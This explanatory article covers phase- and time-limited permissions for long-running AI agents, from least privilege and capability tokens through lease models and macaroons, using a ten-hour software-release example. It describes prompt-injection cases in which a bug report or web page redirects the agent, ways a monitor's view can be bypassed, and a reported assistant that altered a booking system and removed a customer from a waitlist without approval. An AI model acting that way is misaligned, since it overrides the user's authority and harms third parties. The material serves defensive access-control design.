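# Permissions limited by time and by phase of work for long-running AI agents

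## What it means to limit an agent's permissions by time and phase

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and write files, run programs, send messages or buy things. It chooses its next step without a person approving each one. Its permissions are the rules and credentials that determine which of those steps succeed. The simplest arrangement is to grant every permission the task might need when work starts and withdraw them all when it ends, though people may forget to withdraw them. The alternative is to grant each permission only for the part of the work that needs it and require the agent to request anything more. Computer scientists have studied such limits for fifty years, mostly for people and conventional programs. The limits matter more in practice now that agents work unattended for hours or days.

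A *phase* is a named part of a task, such as inspecting or publishing, with its own set of allowed actions. A *standing permission* stays usable whether or not the current work needs it.

### A ten-hour release

Suppose a software team asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a library and publish the corrected version to a public package registry, from which other programmers' machines download it. The job takes ten hours.

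| Phase | Total time | What the agent needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | 90 minutes | Read the source code and bug reports | Writing, running tests, publishing |
| Editing | 300 minutes | Read; write to source files on a separate branch | Running tests, publishing |
| Testing | 180 minutes | Read; run the test suite in an isolated environment | Writing to source files, publishing |
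| Publishing | 30 minutes | Read; upload one package under the project's name | Writing to source files, running tests |

In practice, a phase can occur several times, because the agent returns to editing when a test fails. The times above are the totals for each phase.

With standing permissions, the agent holds the publishing credential from the first minute, although it won't need to publish anything for the first nine and a half hours. A mistake in the second hour could then publish a half-finished version to the registry, and other people's machines would start to download it.

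A credential's exposure can be measured as the number of minutes during which it would work if anyone tried it. The standing publishing credential has an exposure of 600 minutes, while a credential limited to the publishing phase has 30. A single-use token with a ten-minute life, which the agent obtains just before the upload, has at most 10, and fewer if the upload comes sooner, because the token stops working after its first use. The agent spends the other twenty minutes of the phase building the package and writing release notes, which don't require access to the registry.

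Phase limits shorten the other permissions less. The agent reads files in every phase, so it needs read permission for all 600 minutes under any scheme. Write permission drops from 600 minutes to 300, and permission to run tests drops from 600 to 180. Across all four permissions, the total falls from 2,400 permission-minutes to 1,110, a little under half the original. The main reason to use phase limits is therefore to restrict permissions like publishing, which the agent needs only briefly and whose misuse is hard to undo.

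Exposure measures the opportunity for misuse, but it is a poor guide to harm. If a harmful instruction reached the agent at a random moment and the agent obeyed at once, the publishing credential would be live every time under the standing arrangement, 5% of the time under the phase limit, and at most 1.7% of the time with the ten-minute token. But a bad upload takes only seconds, so even a short window is long enough for one. An instruction the agent reads in the first hour can also stay in its working context until the tenth, when publishing is legitimate. Someone still has to check what the agent publishes, because a flaw it writes into the code during editing will go out with the authorised release.

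### The parts of such a system

The governing principle is *least privilege*. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Applied to a whole job, the principle allows the release agent a standing permission to publish, since it will eventually need to. Phase limits apply it to each part of the job.

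Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access for authority. They said designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. In an agent system, the *monitor*, a component outside the agent, checks each action before it takes effect. The monitor also controls movement between phases, letting the task enter the next one only when a condition, the *guard*, holds. In the example, the guard on publishing might be a passing result from the test system. Deciding what should count as proof that a phase has ended is a hard problem. The *ceiling* is the most authority that any grant can give. The user fixes it beforehand, and nothing that happens during the task can raise it.

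A permission often takes the form of a *capability token*, an unforgeable record that lets whoever presents it perform named actions on named resources. Saltzer and Schroeder called it a ticket. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act on outside systems, the token should specify the resource, the operation, any bounds on values, the expiry, whether the holder may pass it on, and which approvals it requires. For the release, a non-transferable token might permit one upload of one package with one version number within ten minutes. Cryptography can make a token impractical to forge, but a thief can still use a stolen one because it works for whoever presents it. A short life limits what the thief gains.

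*Just-in-time access* means issuing a permission only when an action needs it, and for a short time. *Break-glass access* is an emergency override of the normal limits that raises an alarm and leads to a review. The release agent might need it to withdraw the new version if users report, an hour after the publishing phase has closed, that the version destroys their data.

A *confused deputy* is a program that has authority from more than one source and cannot keep them apart, so one party can get it to act with another's authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the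 billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost. Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so that the request came with the user's own right to write to the file.

In language models, this problem takes the form of *prompt injection*, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or tool result as an instruction. In the release example, a bug report from a stranger might contain a sentence telling the agent to publish immediately. If the agent obeys, it uses its own right to publish on behalf of someone who has none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way round authorisation, in which untrusted content takes effect with the user's authority.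 With phase limits, the agent can still be fooled by the bug report, but the attempt fails because the agent has no publishing credential during inspection.

### By clock, by number of uses, by phase

A clock limit ends a temporary permission at a set time, a use limit ends it after a set number of actions, and a phase limit ends it when a part of the work ends, however long that takes. Clock and use limits are old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four, and passwords that expire on a set date or after a set number of uses, so that a compromised password does not stay useful for long.

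The three soon differ in practice. Suppose the team issues the publishing token at minute 570 and, to allow for a slow network, makes it valid for 60 minutes. The upload finishes at minute 578. The agent then writes an announcement and closes the bug report, and the whole job ends at minute 600. The token doesn't expire until minute 630, so it still works for 52 minutes after its task is finished.

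A single-use token would have closed that gap, since the upload would have used it up. But if the agent discovers at the last moment that the version number is already taken, and stops, the unused token stays valid unless it also has an expiry time. A phase limit handles both cases, provided the monitor learns that the phase has ended. However, it doesn't prevent more uploads within the phase, and if the agent spends two days in the publishing phase waiting for a maintainer to answer a question, the credential stays valid for those two days. The sensible design is to use all three limits, so that the permission ends after one upload, after ten minutes, or when the publishing phase ends, whichever comes first.

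*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a name to authority that outlasts its reason, and follows one such permission through a coding task. An agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into a second. At the start it can use only the first file, that file's test and the test command. When it asks for the second file, a rule written before the task began allows the request, and a monitor called Portico issues handles for reading and editing the file. After the agent makes the change and the tests pass, Portico revokes the handles and refuses any further attempt to use them. Within this one task, the same permission is first unjustified, then justified, then stale, and it ends when the tests pass rather than at a set time.

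Santos-Grueiro also ran a comparison system that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. The two systems did equally well on the tasks. Afterwards, the comparison system allowed all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and Portico rejected all ten. That difference was nearly guaranteed by the design, since only Portico could revoke permissions. The equal task performance is more informative, because it means that revocation didn't reduce task success in these cases. The ten attempts don't show how often an agent would try to reuse an old permission on its own.

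### Why agents make an old problem harder

Employees also change tasks throughout the day, but their permissions seldom change with them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that organisations settled for permissions by role because no one could reissue a person's access for every task. An accountant, for example, has the same access all week. This worked tolerably, presumably in part because an accountant who finds a strange instruction in an invoice will usually ask somebody about it.

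Loose permissions are a bigger problem with agents, partly because it is hard to foresee what an agent will need. Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional application works through routes and operations its programmers set out beforehand, whereas an agent turns a goal into a plan, picks tools from their descriptions, and revises the plan as results come back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to agents, similarly says that fixed plans are not enough for long or uncertain tasks and that precise budgets are hard to estimate in complex environments. Because nobody can write an accurate list of the permissions an agent will need, teams err on the side of granting too many. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes how this usually happens. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because the first use looks harmless. The work then grows to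 include fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants wider access than it meant to and moves on. Microsoft adds that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, observes that a short-lived agent gets some protection by accident, because its permissions reset when it stops. It warns that a persistent agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually with no mechanism to detect this. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with authority at all. A system that checks permissions only at start-up has the same weakness, since an approval from the first minute still counts in the tenth hour, whatever has changed in between.

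An agent has to read bug reports, web pages and tool output to do its job, and any of these can contain instructions that redirect it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models inherently do not distinguish between instructions and data, and suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, no filter will fully solve the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsidering whether to use a language model at all where the remaining risk is too great. Withholding permissions mainly reduces the impact.

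An agent can also exceed its instructions when no one is attacking it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

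Official advice now calls for permissions that change with the task. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, to set privileges separately for each sub-task, and to revoke elevated rights as soon as it is finished. They also recommend checking authorisation on every request and using just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. Microsoft's guidance keeps the agent's identity and a minimal role constant, raises its privileges for one workflow, and lowers them automatically afterwards. Neither document reports measurements of how much such limits reduce harm. The six agencies still advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so they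 evidently do not consider careful permissions sufficient.

Agents have one advantage over employees here. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out a set of permissions when someone assigns the work. The study also argues that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential it never received. This holds if the agent has no other way to obtain the credential. But the software may misjudge the task. If it grants too little, the release agent stops at hour six with nobody awake to approve more, and if it grants too much, the agent in effect has standing permissions again.

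## Formal models of permissions that follow the work

Software can grant and withdraw permissions as a job progresses only if it has a record of the job's steps, their order, and how far the work has got. Offices began to keep such records in the 1990s, when they moved paper forms into *workflow* systems, which pass work from one step and person to the next. At first, access controls did not use these records.

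### Permissions that a task uses up

Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, tied each permission to the step that calls for it. In the classical model, a permission joins a subject (a person or program), an object such as a file, and an action. The set of permissions P is therefore a subset of all such triples:

P ⊆ S × O × A

If the triple exists, the subject may repeat the action any number of times. Thomas and Sandhu add a usage count, U, and an *authorisation step*, AS:

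P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

An authorisation step is like a signature on a paper form. Any sales clerk might be entitled to sign an order, but when a particular clerk signs order 1208, the signature activates a set of permissions for that order alone. Each permission can be used a set number of times, after which the system no longer allows the action. No permission belongs to two steps at once, so the system can always trace it to the work it was granted for.

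A step lies dormant until a task invokes it. If the processing succeeds, the step becomes valid and its permissions take effect. It becomes invalid when its last permitted use is over or someone revokes it, and the system then deletes it. A valid step can also go on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. In the ten-hour release, the publishing step could have an upload permission that can be used only once. The step could go on hold during the two-day wait for a maintainer's answer, and the permission would return only when the answer arrived.

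Designers can also require that one step come before another, or that two steps never be valid at the same time. A rule that editing and publishing are never valid at the same time would stop the agent from uploading code it can still change.

Thomas and Sandhu wanted software to switch permissions because an administrator doing it by hand would have to follow every running job, which they called "error-prone and impossible". They had already argued in *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (1993) that long-lived tasks, rather than individual users and files, should be the unit of access control. The 1997 model was still a design, with a prototype under construction.

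Atluri and Huang (1996), in *An Authorization Model for Workflows*, had the same aim but used a simpler unit of authorisation. They represented workflows as Petri nets, a graphical notation for processes. The system grants and revokes privileges as the workflow progresses, so a subject can access an object only while the task is running. As Thomas and Sandhu describe it, an authorisation in that model is one subject's privilege on one object for an interval. The release agent's upload right would therefore be limited to a phase, but the agent could use it any number of times during that phase.

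Both models require someone to write down the workflow beforehand and some way to tell when a step is over. In an office, the end of a step is usually easy to detect, since a clerk hands in the form.

### Roles on a timetable

Other systems tie permissions to time. *TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) extends role-based access control, in which people get permissions through a job function such as nurse or account manager. It makes a role available only at certain times and lets a change in one role trigger a change in another. In its hospital example, the role of doctor on night duty is enabled every evening, which triggers the matching nurse's role. The trainee nurses' role is enabled two hours after the day nurses' role, because the day nurses are at first too busy with urgent work to look after trainees. A security officer can override the timetable at any moment, for example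 by disabling the trainee role for only the nurse who has done something dangerous. If instructions to enable and disable a role have equal priority, the instruction to disable it takes precedence.

Triggers can contradict themselves or each other. Take the rule "when role R is enabled, disable R". If it fires, it cancels its own cause and so should not have fired, but if it doesn't fire, its condition holds and it should have. Two rules can also conflict. If enabling R disables S and enabling S disables R, a request to enable both at once has two equally valid outcomes. Bertino and colleagues check the rules before use, with an algorithm that graphs which events cause or block others and rejects any rule set whose graph has a loop containing a blocking link. A set that passes has exactly one possible behaviour for any series of requests. The check takes time at most proportional to the square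 of the size of the rule set, though it may reject some harmless sets. Phase limits need the same care, since "entering testing switches off writing" is also a trigger.

A timetable suits a hospital shift, which ends at a fixed hour whatever state the ward is in, but it suits the release badly because testing can overrun. Suppose the team enables a publishing role from 17:30 to 18:00 and the tests finish forty minutes late. The agent can then publish throughout that half-hour, while it is still testing, but can't publish at 18:10, when the package is ready.

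### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Phase limits need a monitor that follows events, and there is a mathematical limit to what such a monitor can do. The result comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which covers any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider showed that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

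1. Each run can be judged by itself, without comparison to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider described them with *security automata*, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. One of his examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, where sending is possible. The first read moves it to a state that has no move for sending, so if the program then tries to send, the monitor stops it.

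The release needs an automaton with two states, *untested* and *tested*. A passing test result leads to the tested state, any write to the source code leads back to untested, and only the tested state allows an upload. This is stricter than "publish after the tests have passed", because an agent that then changes one line cannot publish until the tests pass again. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that a monitor can enforce access rules that depend on history, as this one does.

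A monitor can't enforce the rule that the fix must eventually come out. However long the agent has delayed, it might still publish the fix, so the monitor can never detect a violation. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. A monitor also can't precisely enforce the rule that the package must reveal nothing about a secret, because whether information has leaked depends partly on what the output would have been in other runs.

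Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties that involve time. For example, a monitor can't enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. It can enforce an 18:00 expiry by refusing uploads after 18:00, but it can't ensure that the tests finish by then.

Schneider's result also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step. Meeting the second assumption takes work because a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them obscure, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. The same is true of "upload" in the release, where a build script might reach the registry by a route the team had forgotten.

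### Rules that leave a job impossible to finish

A monitor that refuses everything satisfies every safety property, so someone has to check separately that the rules leave a way to complete the work. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) studies this as the *workflow satisfiability problem*, which is to decide whether every step can be assigned to a person authorised for it without violating the constraints between steps.

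Their example is a grant proposal at a university. A faculty member prepares it, an account clerk does the budget, a regulation expert and an account manager review it, and an account manager submits it. Four different people must do the first four steps. The clerk must belong to the same department as the faculty member, no reviewer may have a conflict of interest with the faculty member, and the manager who reviewed the proposal must also submit it. Every rule is reasonable, but a small department may have no set of people who can satisfy them all.

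The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Wang and Li showed that it is NP-complete even when the only constraints are that two given steps need different people. That version includes the problem of colouring a map so that neighbours differ, with steps as countries and people as colours. But real workflows have few steps, which makes the problem much easier. With *k* steps, any step that at least *k* people may perform can be assigned last, since the other steps occupy at most *k* − 1 of them. The search needs to cover only the remaining steps, with at most *k*ᵏ combinations of people, or 3,125 for a five-step job. This shortcut doesn't work with constraints such as "in the same department", though trying every assignment may still be practical for a short workflow.

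The release could hit the same problem with only two agents. Suppose agent A may edit or publish, agent B may only edit, and the team forbids whoever edited the code to publish it. If B edits, A can publish, but if A edits, nobody can. A monitor that checks only whether each step breaks a rule would let A start editing, and the job would get stuck hours later. The team can avoid this by checking that the agents can complete every step within the rules, both before work begins and whenever an agent revises the plan.

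Wang and Li also asked whether a workflow can still be completed when people are absent. They distinguish people who are missing from the start, people who leave for good during the work, and people who come and go. Checking the second and third cases is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP-complete. For example, if publishing needs approval from one particular maintainer, the job can't be completed without that person.

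### A lease below a fixed ceiling

In these models, the worker is assumed to stay the same from one step to the next. A long-running agent, however, can store new instructions in its memory, load a tool or hand part of the job to another agent, all under one grant. This can lead to what Surapani and colleagues call *authority drift*, in which the permission in force at a tool becomes broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than what the user granted at the start. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates a *grant*, which delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an *approval*, by which a person confirms a sensitive action or widens the grant. It also warns against carrying permissions over from one boundary to the next, since the right to read a document need not include the right to send it anywhere.

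Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, offer a formal model of grants to an agent that changes. They separate how much authority should be active now, how much can ever be active, and whether the old grant is still valid at all. The active authority takes the form of a *lease* with five fields: a goal, a phase, a set of resources, a set of effect types, and a budget that limits the number of protected actions. A protected action is one that has to pass the monitor. The release might use these leases:

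| Field | Ceiling | Testing | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Release the fix | Release the fix | Release the fix |
| Phase | Whole release | Testing | Publishing |
| Resources | Source branch, bug reports, test environment, registry package | Source branch, test environment | Source branch, registry package |
| Effect types | Read, write source, run tests, upload package | Read, run tests | Read, upload package |
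| Budget | 3,000 actions | 500 actions | 40 actions |

A lease covers every effect whose type is in its set of effect types and whose resources are in its set of resources. The effect types therefore have to be narrow. If the type were "write", an editing lease that included the bug reports for reading would also let the agent rewrite them. The budget is a single count for all actions, so a budget of 40 could include several uploads. To allow only one upload, the team would have to put uploading in a separate grant with a budget of one. Zhang and Zhang chose a count instead of a deadline to keep the mathematics simple, and note that a system could use both.

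For two leases under the same grant, L′ is at or below L, written L′ ≼ L, if its goal and phase are the same as L's or parts of them, its resources and effect types are subsets of L's, and its budget is no larger. The overlap of two leases, written L ⊓ L′, has the smaller of their budgets and the common part of every other field. Both working leases in the table are below the ceiling, but neither is below the other, because only one includes running tests and only the other includes uploading.

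In this model the ceiling is a set of effects, *B*. Whenever the system proposes new authority for the agent, the monitor applies one rule:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ *B*

Suppose the agent enters the publishing phase, and a web page has persuaded it to ask for the right to add a maintainer. It proposes permissions to read, upload and add maintainers. Adding maintainers is outside *B*, so the intersection removes that permission, however good the agent's reasons look. Only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

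Below the ceiling, an agent's authority may shrink at any time without justification. Any change that adds a right requires evidence, which the grant specifies in advance. This evidence condition is the guard. Moving from testing to publishing counts as an increase because the agent gains the right to upload, even though it loses the right to run tests.

This step is also Zhang and Zhang's clearest case of authority that must change while the agent stays the same. They define the *need* at a given moment as the collection of effect sets that would each allow at least one way of completing the current step. During testing, the agent can finish without an upload, but once it enters publishing, every possible plan includes one. The model, its memory and its list of tools can be identical before and after, so a system that reconsiders permissions only when an agent's tools change would miss the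 new need. The need can also change within a phase, for instance if a test program that ran locally is replaced by one that reports its results to a remote server.

When permissions automatically track what an agent needs, the system works out that need from the agent's own state and plans. An attacker who can alter those could therefore choose the permissions.

Evidence that justified more authority normally remains, so the active lease tends to grow to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang recommend dropping any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last change of phase. The agent can regain the permission with the same evidence, so this reduces ordinary exposure more than it hinders an attacker.

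### Changes that a grant may survive

The ceiling limits what an agent can do but does not check whether the agent is still the one the user approved. Each grant therefore has a separate list, the *transition envelope*, of the kinds of change after which it stays valid. If any other kind of change occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action only reads a file.

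Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date, and some events belong to more than one:

- a new model, new instructions or new lasting memory;
- a new or altered tool, credential or network connection;
- a new sub-agent;
- a new phase;
- outside content, such as a web page, that becomes a lasting instruction;
- a change to the safeguards themselves, such as the sandbox or the approval policy.

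For the release, the team might list revised plans, edits to the source and entry into each of the four phases as allowed changes. If the model's provider then replaced the model in the seventh hour, the grant would stop, even though the ceiling hadn't changed. Removing an unapproved tool wouldn't revive a suspended grant, because the test covers every change since the user issued the grant. If the team lists "enter publishing", the agent can enter that phase on its own once the guard holds. Otherwise, the grant ends at that point and the user must issue another.

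How strict to make the list is a matter of judgement. An exact fingerprint of the agent would catch every change, but it would also stop the work whenever the agent saved a harmless note. Asking the user before each action would work, but it would interrupt them every time the agent acted.

### A narrower lease for a sub-agent

Long jobs often involve sub-agents, and each handover is a chance for authority to spread. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the usual delegation standards can record who passed authority to whom, but provide no mechanism that computes and enforces a reduction at each handover. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several ways to restrict delegation: to a subset of actions or resources, to stated conditions, to a maximum number of handovers, to a period of time, or to cases in which several people agree. Zhang and Zhang require the first, and a finite number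 of handovers:

child's lease ≼ parent's lease ⊓ sub-task's lease

Suppose the release agent keeps editing while a sub-agent tests an earlier version. The sub-agent's phase must be part of its parent's, so the release agent needs a lease for a wider phase, say *preparing*, that includes both editing and testing. This lease lets the parent read, write source and run tests, with a limit of 800 actions. The request for the sub-task includes reading, running tests and network access, with a limit of 200 actions. The sub-agent gets only the overlap, which is reading and running tests, with a limit of 200 actions. It can't write because the sub-task doesn't require it, and it can't use the network because the parent never had network access. It also can't upload anything, even though the user's ceiling for the whole job includes uploading.

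One drawback of this arrangement is that the parent now holds editing and testing permissions together, which the original four phases kept apart. Another is that the ordering compares each child's budget with the parent's but doesn't add up the children's budgets. Ten sub-agents with 200 actions each would pass, even though their total of 2,000 exceeds the parent's limit of 800. To limit totals, as it would for uploads, a team needs a shared counter or a stricter template for sub-agents.

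The agent may also choose its helpers badly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests requiring a separate permission to grant permissions to others, because an agent that is good at a job may be a poor judge of whether another agent can be trusted with it. An outside verifier could approve the transfer instead.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang's main result is that, if the assumptions below hold, every protected effect in a run belongs to at least one ceiling that the user issued. Changes to an agent therefore cannot let it produce protected effects beyond what the user granted.

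The proof is short. For an action that the monitor admits,

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ *B*

The first inclusion holds if the monitor's account of the action covers everything the action does. The second holds because the monitor admits only actions that satisfy it, and the third follows from the intersection with the ceiling. Each sub-agent's lease is within its parent's, and so on up to a ceiling set by the user. Since only admitted actions can produce protected effects, applying this argument to each admitted action covers the whole run.

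The detailed version of the theorem rests on six assumptions, each of which could fail in the release:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Protected effects come only from actions that the monitor admits | A build script reaches the registry without passing the monitor |
| Sound view | The monitor's estimate of what the agent could bring about covers everything it really could | The agent gains a network tool, and the monitor still uses the old list |
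| Sound admission | The monitor admits an action only if all the lease's conditions hold in its view | A fault makes the monitor skip a check |
| Narrowing delegation | Each child's lease is within its parent's and the sub-task's, and the chain of handovers is finite | A sub-agent inherits the parent's full credentials |
| Monitor integrity | Nothing under the agent's control can alter the monitor, its leases or its log | The right to edit files extends to the monitor's settings |
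| One lease per action | A single lease covers all the effects of an action | The monitor combines one lease's right to upload with another lease's package |

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang show that the bound fails without it even when the other five hold. In their construction, the agent's software adds a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs a permitted test whose output goes to a remote server. The monitor classifies the test as local and admits it, and this can happen any number of times. The monitor can't always predict an action's effects exactly, because an agent that can run programs can do anything a program can, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. It therefore has to overestimate the possible effects and refuse some harmless actions. An isolated test environment helps because it limits what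 a test can affect, whatever the test contains.

Even with all six assumptions in place, the theorem guarantees only that the agent stays within *B*. *B* includes uploading from the first minute, so an upload in the second hour would not contradict the theorem. The narrower testing lease would block it, but that protection is only as good as the guard on widening the lease, and much weaker if the agent can supply the evidence itself. The monitor also checks the phase of each action, but this relies on what Zhang and Zhang call a semantic oracle, a component that judges whether an action fits the user's goal and phase. They assume one and leave building it to later work. In the worst case, then, the agent can do as much as it could with standing permissions up to the same ceiling, though the theorem guarantees that this worst case doesn't grow as the agent learns, loads tools or delegates.

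The theorem also applies only to individual effects. Reading a secret and sending a message may each be within the ceiling but together disclose the secret. A monitor that checks each effect separately can't rule that out, so Zhang and Zhang recommend separately tracking where information goes.

The paper gives no general method for choosing the ceiling, reports no experiment, and does not estimate how often agents drift beyond their grants. It proposes a study that would replay tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways. The study would record how often old grants persisted, how often an agent then had an effect outside its original limits, how often a harmless change stopped the work, and how often the user had to authorise the agent again.

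## Capability tokens, expiry and revocation

A lease exists inside the team's own monitor, but the release agent uploads its package to a public registry that another organisation runs. The registry has no access to the monitor's records, so the request has to include proof of what the agent may do, which a capability token provides.

### From a protected list to a token that travels

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) described protection for computers that ran several people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified the actions the computation could perform on it, such as reading or executing. A program used a capability by giving its position in the list, and couldn't forge one because only the operating system could change the list.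 The system added and removed capabilities while the program ran, so even in this early design a computation's permissions could change during a job.

A protected list of permissions works inside one computer, but a permission sent to another computer is data that the recipient can copy and edit. Web services mostly use bearer tokens, such as cookies and API keys, which are secrets that work for anyone who has them. Bearer tokens are easy to use but hard to share safely, because the holder usually has to pass on the whole permission or none of it.

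*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a bearer token that its holder can weaken by adding restrictions before passing it on. Weakening a token this way is called *attenuation*. The holder doesn't have to ask the issuing service for a new token or run a proxy that forwards every request.

### The signature chain

A macaroon is a few lines of text followed by a signature. The signature comes from a keyed hash, written H(key, text) here. The hash is quick to compute, but only with the key, and nobody can work backwards from the result to the key.

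The service that issues the macaroon chooses an identifier and a secret root key K, and computes the first signature:

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

It gives the holder the identifier and s₀. To add a restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a *caveat*, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next hash:

s₁ = H(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = H(s₁, second caveat)

The narrower token contains the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When someone presents it, the service starts from K, repeats every step and compares its result with s₂. It then tests each caveat against the request.

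Whoever has this token can narrow it again by computing s₃ from s₂. To widen it by removing the second caveat, they would need s₁, which they can't recover from s₂. If they edit a caveat, the signature no longer matches. Adding a looser caveat doesn't help either, because every caveat must hold. A token with one caveat that ends it at 17:50 and another at 19:00 stops working at 17:50.

The restrictions don't bind anyone who still has the wider token. The release agent must therefore never receive the original.

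Keyed hashes are fast enough to make a new token for every action. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for an RSA signature, a common public-key method. But only the issuing service can verify a macaroon, because verification requires K and anyone with K can forge tokens. A public-key version avoids this restriction but is slower.

Caveats also don't restrict anything their author didn't think of. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Macaroons issued before the change don't mention operations, because reading was the only one, so they would also permit deletion. The service can avoid this by refusing the new operation to old macaroons, or by putting its version number in each macaroon.

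### A token for the publishing phase

Suppose the release job starts at 08:00 and enters the publishing phase at 17:30. By 17:40 the package is ready to upload. The team's control service, which the agent can't alter, has a macaroon for the project's whole registry account. It adds five caveats:

| Caveat | New signature | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Upload version 2.4.1 of this package | s₁ = H(s₀, caveat 1) | Other operations, packages and versions |
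| Branch *release-fix*, commit 9e41c7 | s₂ = H(s₁, caveat 2) | Uploading different code |
| One use, serial number 7731 | s₃ = H(s₂, caveat 3) | A second upload |
| Before 17:50 | s₄ = H(s₃, caveat 4) | Use after ten minutes |
| The workflow service confirms the publishing phase | s₅ = H(s₄, caveat 5) | Use in any other phase |

The agent receives the identifier, the caveats and s₅. The registry can check the first caveat against the request and the fourth against its clock. The commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, is harder to check because the registry receives only the finished package. The registry needs a signed record from the build system showing which commit the package was built from. The hash chain can't count uses, so the registry has to store serial number 7731 after its first use. It can delete the number at 17:50, when the token expires.

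The fifth is a *third-party caveat*, which only another service can satisfy. It works as follows:

1. The control service chooses a fresh random key, R. It encrypts R, together with the condition "this job is in the publishing phase", so that only the workflow service can read them.
2. It encrypts R again with s₄ as the key. Both encrypted texts go into the caveat, and s₅ covers them both.
3. Just before uploading, the agent sends the first encrypted text to the workflow service, which decrypts it and looks up the current phase.
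4. If the job is in the publishing phase, the workflow service returns a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, with R as its root key. It can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry after 30 seconds.
5. The agent binds the discharge to the main token by hashing their signatures together, which stops a dishonest recipient from reusing the discharge with another token.
6. The registry recomputes the chain as far as s₄, uses s₄ to decrypt R, and checks the discharge.

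The agent can't make its own discharge because it has s₅ but not s₄, which it would need to decrypt R. If the agent returns to editing at 17:43, the workflow service stops issuing discharges, and the token is useless by 17:43:30 at the latest. The registry doesn't have to contact the workflow service or need any information about the team's phases. But the token's reliability depends on whether the workflow service identifies the phase correctly.

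### AgentCap's token, field by field

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capability tokens to the tool calls of language-model agents. When an agent proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token. A separate gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the tool. The policy engine signs each token with a private key, so any component with the matching public key can verify the signature without contacting the policy engine.

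The token has thirteen fields, which might look like this for the release:

| Field | Value for the release |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | 7731 |
| Agent | Release agent |
| Action | Upload |
| Resource | The project's package |
| Declared intent | Publish the fix |
| Session | Today's release job |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 17:40:00 |
| Expiry | 17:40:30 |
| Initial call budget | 1 |
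| Prerequisites | Permission to run the tests |
| Exclusion groups | Not to be held with permission to write source |
| Audit reference | Record of the decision to issue the token |

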